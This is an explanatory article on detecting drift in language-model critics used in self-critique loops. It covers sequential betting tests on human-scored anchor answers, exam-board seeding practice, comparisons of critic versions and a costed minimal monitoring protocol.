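eᵢ = 1 + λᵢ(gᵢ − g₀)

The stake, λᵢ, depends only on earlier readings and is capped so the money can't become negative. If the critic hasn't changed, gᵢ averages g₀ and eᵢ averages 1. A second gambler bets on a stricter critic, using the same formula with a minus sign before λᵢ. With R criteria there are 2R gamblers, and the alarm sounds when any gambler's money reaches 2R/α, where α is the accepted risk of ever raising a false alarm.

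### An example with ten anchors

Suppose people have scored ten application essays out of 10, and the loop passes essays that score at least 8.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Original critic | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 6.4 |
| Current critic | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 7.6 |

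The critic was lenient by 0.4 points from the start, and its standard has since fallen by another 1.2. It now passes six of the essays instead of three.

Dividing the scores by 10 gives a g₀ of 0.52. Essay A now has a g of 0.65, so with a stake of 1.5 it multiplies the gambler's money by about 1.2. Essay J has a g of 0.50 and multiplies it by 0.97. Reading all ten essays once multiplies the money by 2.3. With one criterion and a 10 per cent risk of a false alarm, the alarm sounds when the money reaches 20 units, which takes about 36 essay readings.

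A team that plans a single check can subtract the original critic's score from the current critic's score for each essay. The average rise is 1.2 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.8, so ten new readings are enough to detect a shift this large. The betting test needs more readings because it allows unlimited checks and compares each reading with an average baseline, not with the same essay's original score.

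### How well the method worked

Li simulated streams of 1,200 answers in which the critic changed after the first 300. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the critic, which raised average scores by up to 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. With 200 anchors and a reading after every fifth answer, the method attributed the change in scores to the critic in all 60 runs. Li's comparison with other tests gives a detection rate of 97 per cent, so two of those alarms probably came before the critic changed. With 50 anchors and a reading after every twentieth answer, the method detected the update in only 4 of 60 runs.

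A softer critic is an easy test of attribution because it raises scores, and the product test reacts only to falling ones. Li therefore also gave the original model a stricter prompt, which lowered most of its scores by between 0.04 and 0.15. In half of these runs, the product had also become worse. The method attributed the change to the critic in 110 of 120 runs with a guard window of 300 answers, but in only 91 with a window of 50. On a second dataset, which contained summaries, the prompt lowered scores by more, and the method was right in all 120 runs with the longer window. However, it detected the model update in only 50 of 60 runs on that dataset.

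With too few anchor readings, the method can mistake a change in the critic for a change in the product, which can be worse than raising no alarm. This happened in 48 of 60 runs when Li artificially lowered the critic's scores by 0.25 and used the sparse anchors. The lower scores triggered the product test long before the anchor test had enough evidence.

A self-critique loop rarely lasts long enough for this test. In the model-update experiment, the typical alarm came 498 answers (about 100 anchor readings) after the change, whereas a loop might run for five rounds. A developer would have to pool readings from many loops, such as all those from the fifth round.

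### How exam boards do it

Exam boards used the same idea long before language models. Senior examiners agree marks for some candidates' answers, and the board mixes these "seeds" into other examiners' on-screen work. Seeds typically make up about 5 per cent of the answers, according to *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), a report by England's exam regulator, Ofqual. Examiners don't know which answers are seeds or what marks the senior examiners agreed. Under WJEC's *Marking of examination scripts*, an examiner who misses the required standard must stop marking that question until they have discussed the problem with a senior colleague.

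The prompt for an anchor should leave out its agreed human score, because seeing it could influence the critic. *Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) cites research in which supervisors departed less from an examiner's mark when they could see it. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that language models also move towards earlier scores they can see.

Examiners' standards drift, but not always in the same direction. Baird and colleagues describe one study in which nine of ten examiners became stricter over a week, and another in which examiners started strict and became more lenient. In their own analysis of geography and psychology exams, they found no drift within a marking season. In geography, differences between examiners accounted for 3 to 6 per cent of the variation in marks, and changes in individual examiners over the season accounted for at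 most 2 per cent.

Scoring drift can have a tiny effect on final results. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes research published in 2019 in which essay scoring became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. This is weak evidence about critics in loops, because examiners don't normally read several drafts of the same essay along with their own comments on each.

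### Anchors inside the loop's history

Li's critic scores each anchor separately, which suits a product monitor. In a self-critique loop, however, the history may make the critic more lenient, as it probably did for GPT-3.5 in the essay experiment. A fresh copy without that history would score the anchors the same in round five as in round one, so the test would not detect the change.

To detect this kind of drift, the developer has to put some anchors into the history. After a given round, a program copies the conversation, replaces the latest draft with an anchor and asks the critic for a score. It then deletes the copy, so the anchor can't affect the real loop. The current critic also scores the same anchor in a fresh context. The total movement on that anchor then divides into two parts:

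score in history − original score = [fresh score now − original score] + [score in history − fresh score now]

The first bracket measures changes to the model, its weights or its instructions. The second measures the effect of the history, and can be calculated without human scores.

Suppose the bottom row of the ten-essay table came from a critic with five rounds of history, while a fresh copy still gave the scores in the middle row. Anchors scored by the fresh copy would show no movement, even though the history had lowered the standard by 1.2 points.

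The comparison has its own weaknesses. An anchor about someone else's life doesn't fit a conversation about one applicant, and the critic may react to the mismatch. The loop's own first draft fits better, but usually has no human score. *Marking consistency over time*, by Pinot de Moira, Massey and colleagues, also cites a study in which examiners marked weak work more harshly after reading strong work. If critics do the same, a weak anchor placed after several polished drafts could score too low and hide leniency. Anchors of about the same quality as the current draft reduce this problem. Khullar and colleagues found that models are most lenient towards work they have just written, so anchors by other writers may understate the drift.

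No published study appears to have tracked inserted anchors over the rounds of a self-critique loop. Zhang and Yang ran a six-round revision test on 40 research proposals. The proposals improved by 0.3 standard deviations, with no sign that the gains depended on which critic had guided the revisions, though the test could have missed effects smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The critics had no memory of earlier rounds, and Zhang and Yang note that the test doesn't cover loops with a shared history.

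### Changes that an average misses

Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, used pre-scored essays to look for changes in examiners' severity, accuracy and use of the points on the scale. Li's test tracks only the average gap, so it can miss changes in accuracy or use of the scale.

The replacement of Gemma 3 by Gemma 4 shows how much an average can hide. Zhang and Yang found that the newer critic was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter on average across 220 research proposals. But it was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. They recommend checking a new critic on anchors that include known good and known flawed work, in this order:

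| Question | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Can the critic still tell answers apart? | More than half the scores are identical, or good and flawed anchors score almost the same | Don't use the new critic |
| Has the order of the answers changed? | The versions disagree more with each other than either does with itself on a second reading | Re-score the old answers, or keep the old critic |
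| Has the whole scale moved? | More than 10 per cent of pass-or-fail verdicts differ | Adjust the scores using the anchors |

The check takes about 200 calls to the models. About 24 anchors are enough if the critic still uses its scale properly.

The direction of a change is hard to predict. On the same 48 anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's more capable v4-pro was 0.42 more lenient than v4-flash. Anchors can also give a wrong estimate of a change's size. The two GPT versions disagreed on 12.5 per cent of pass-or-fail verdicts for the anchors, but on 33 per cent for the 220 proposals.

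A newer critic isn't necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared critics on four sets of answers with known labels. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a significant change in accuracy. Among Qwen3 models, accuracy improved reliably only from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and only on two of the four sets. The newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

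Repeated readings don't correct such biases. On one set, a majority vote over five readings raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent, because the model kept making the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues also recommend logging every reply the software can't read. In their own debate experiment, the program counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A but didn't record how often this happened. In a loop, such a default score could look like a change in the critic.

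### A minimal protocol and its cost

A developer with limited time could combine these methods as follows:

1. Choose 24 answers to the kind of task the loop handles, including clearly good, clearly bad and borderline ones. Have three people score each answer, and keep the answers out of prompts and training data.
2. Have the original critic score each anchor three times in a fresh context. Store the raw replies with the model version, rubric and settings.
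3. Repeat the fresh readings on fixed dates, and whenever the model or its instructions change. Check the spread and order of the scores as well as their average.
4. On the same dates, insert each anchor into the final round of three different loops, and compare the results with the fresh scores.
5. If either comparison shows a shift, stop automatic acceptance and have the original critic re-score recently accepted answers in a fresh context.

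Checking on fixed dates keeps the number of tests small, and the developer can divide the accepted risk of a false alarm among them. A team that wants to check after every reading needs the betting test. People also have to score some recent answers, because fixed anchors can't reveal the loss of agreement that Kleinkop and colleagues describe when new kinds of cases arrive. If the loop trains its critic, the developer can also use the anchors to help decide when to stop, as Liu and colleagues did with human-checked tasks.

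The first set of readings takes 72 calls, and each later check takes 144. If a developer runs 1,000 five-round loops between checks, each check adds about 3 per cent to the number of critic calls. Li puts the price of a short call to a strong critic at about 0.16 cents. Even if the calls with history cost ten times as much, the first readings and one check would cost less than $2. The human scores cost far more, because three people would need 12 hours in total to score 24 anchors at ten minutes per essay.

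If the difference between an anchor's score in history and its fresh score has a standard deviation of 1 point across anchors, 24 anchors give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of about 0.6 points. Detecting a 0.2-point shift with the same reliability would take about 200 anchors and 100 hours of human scoring.
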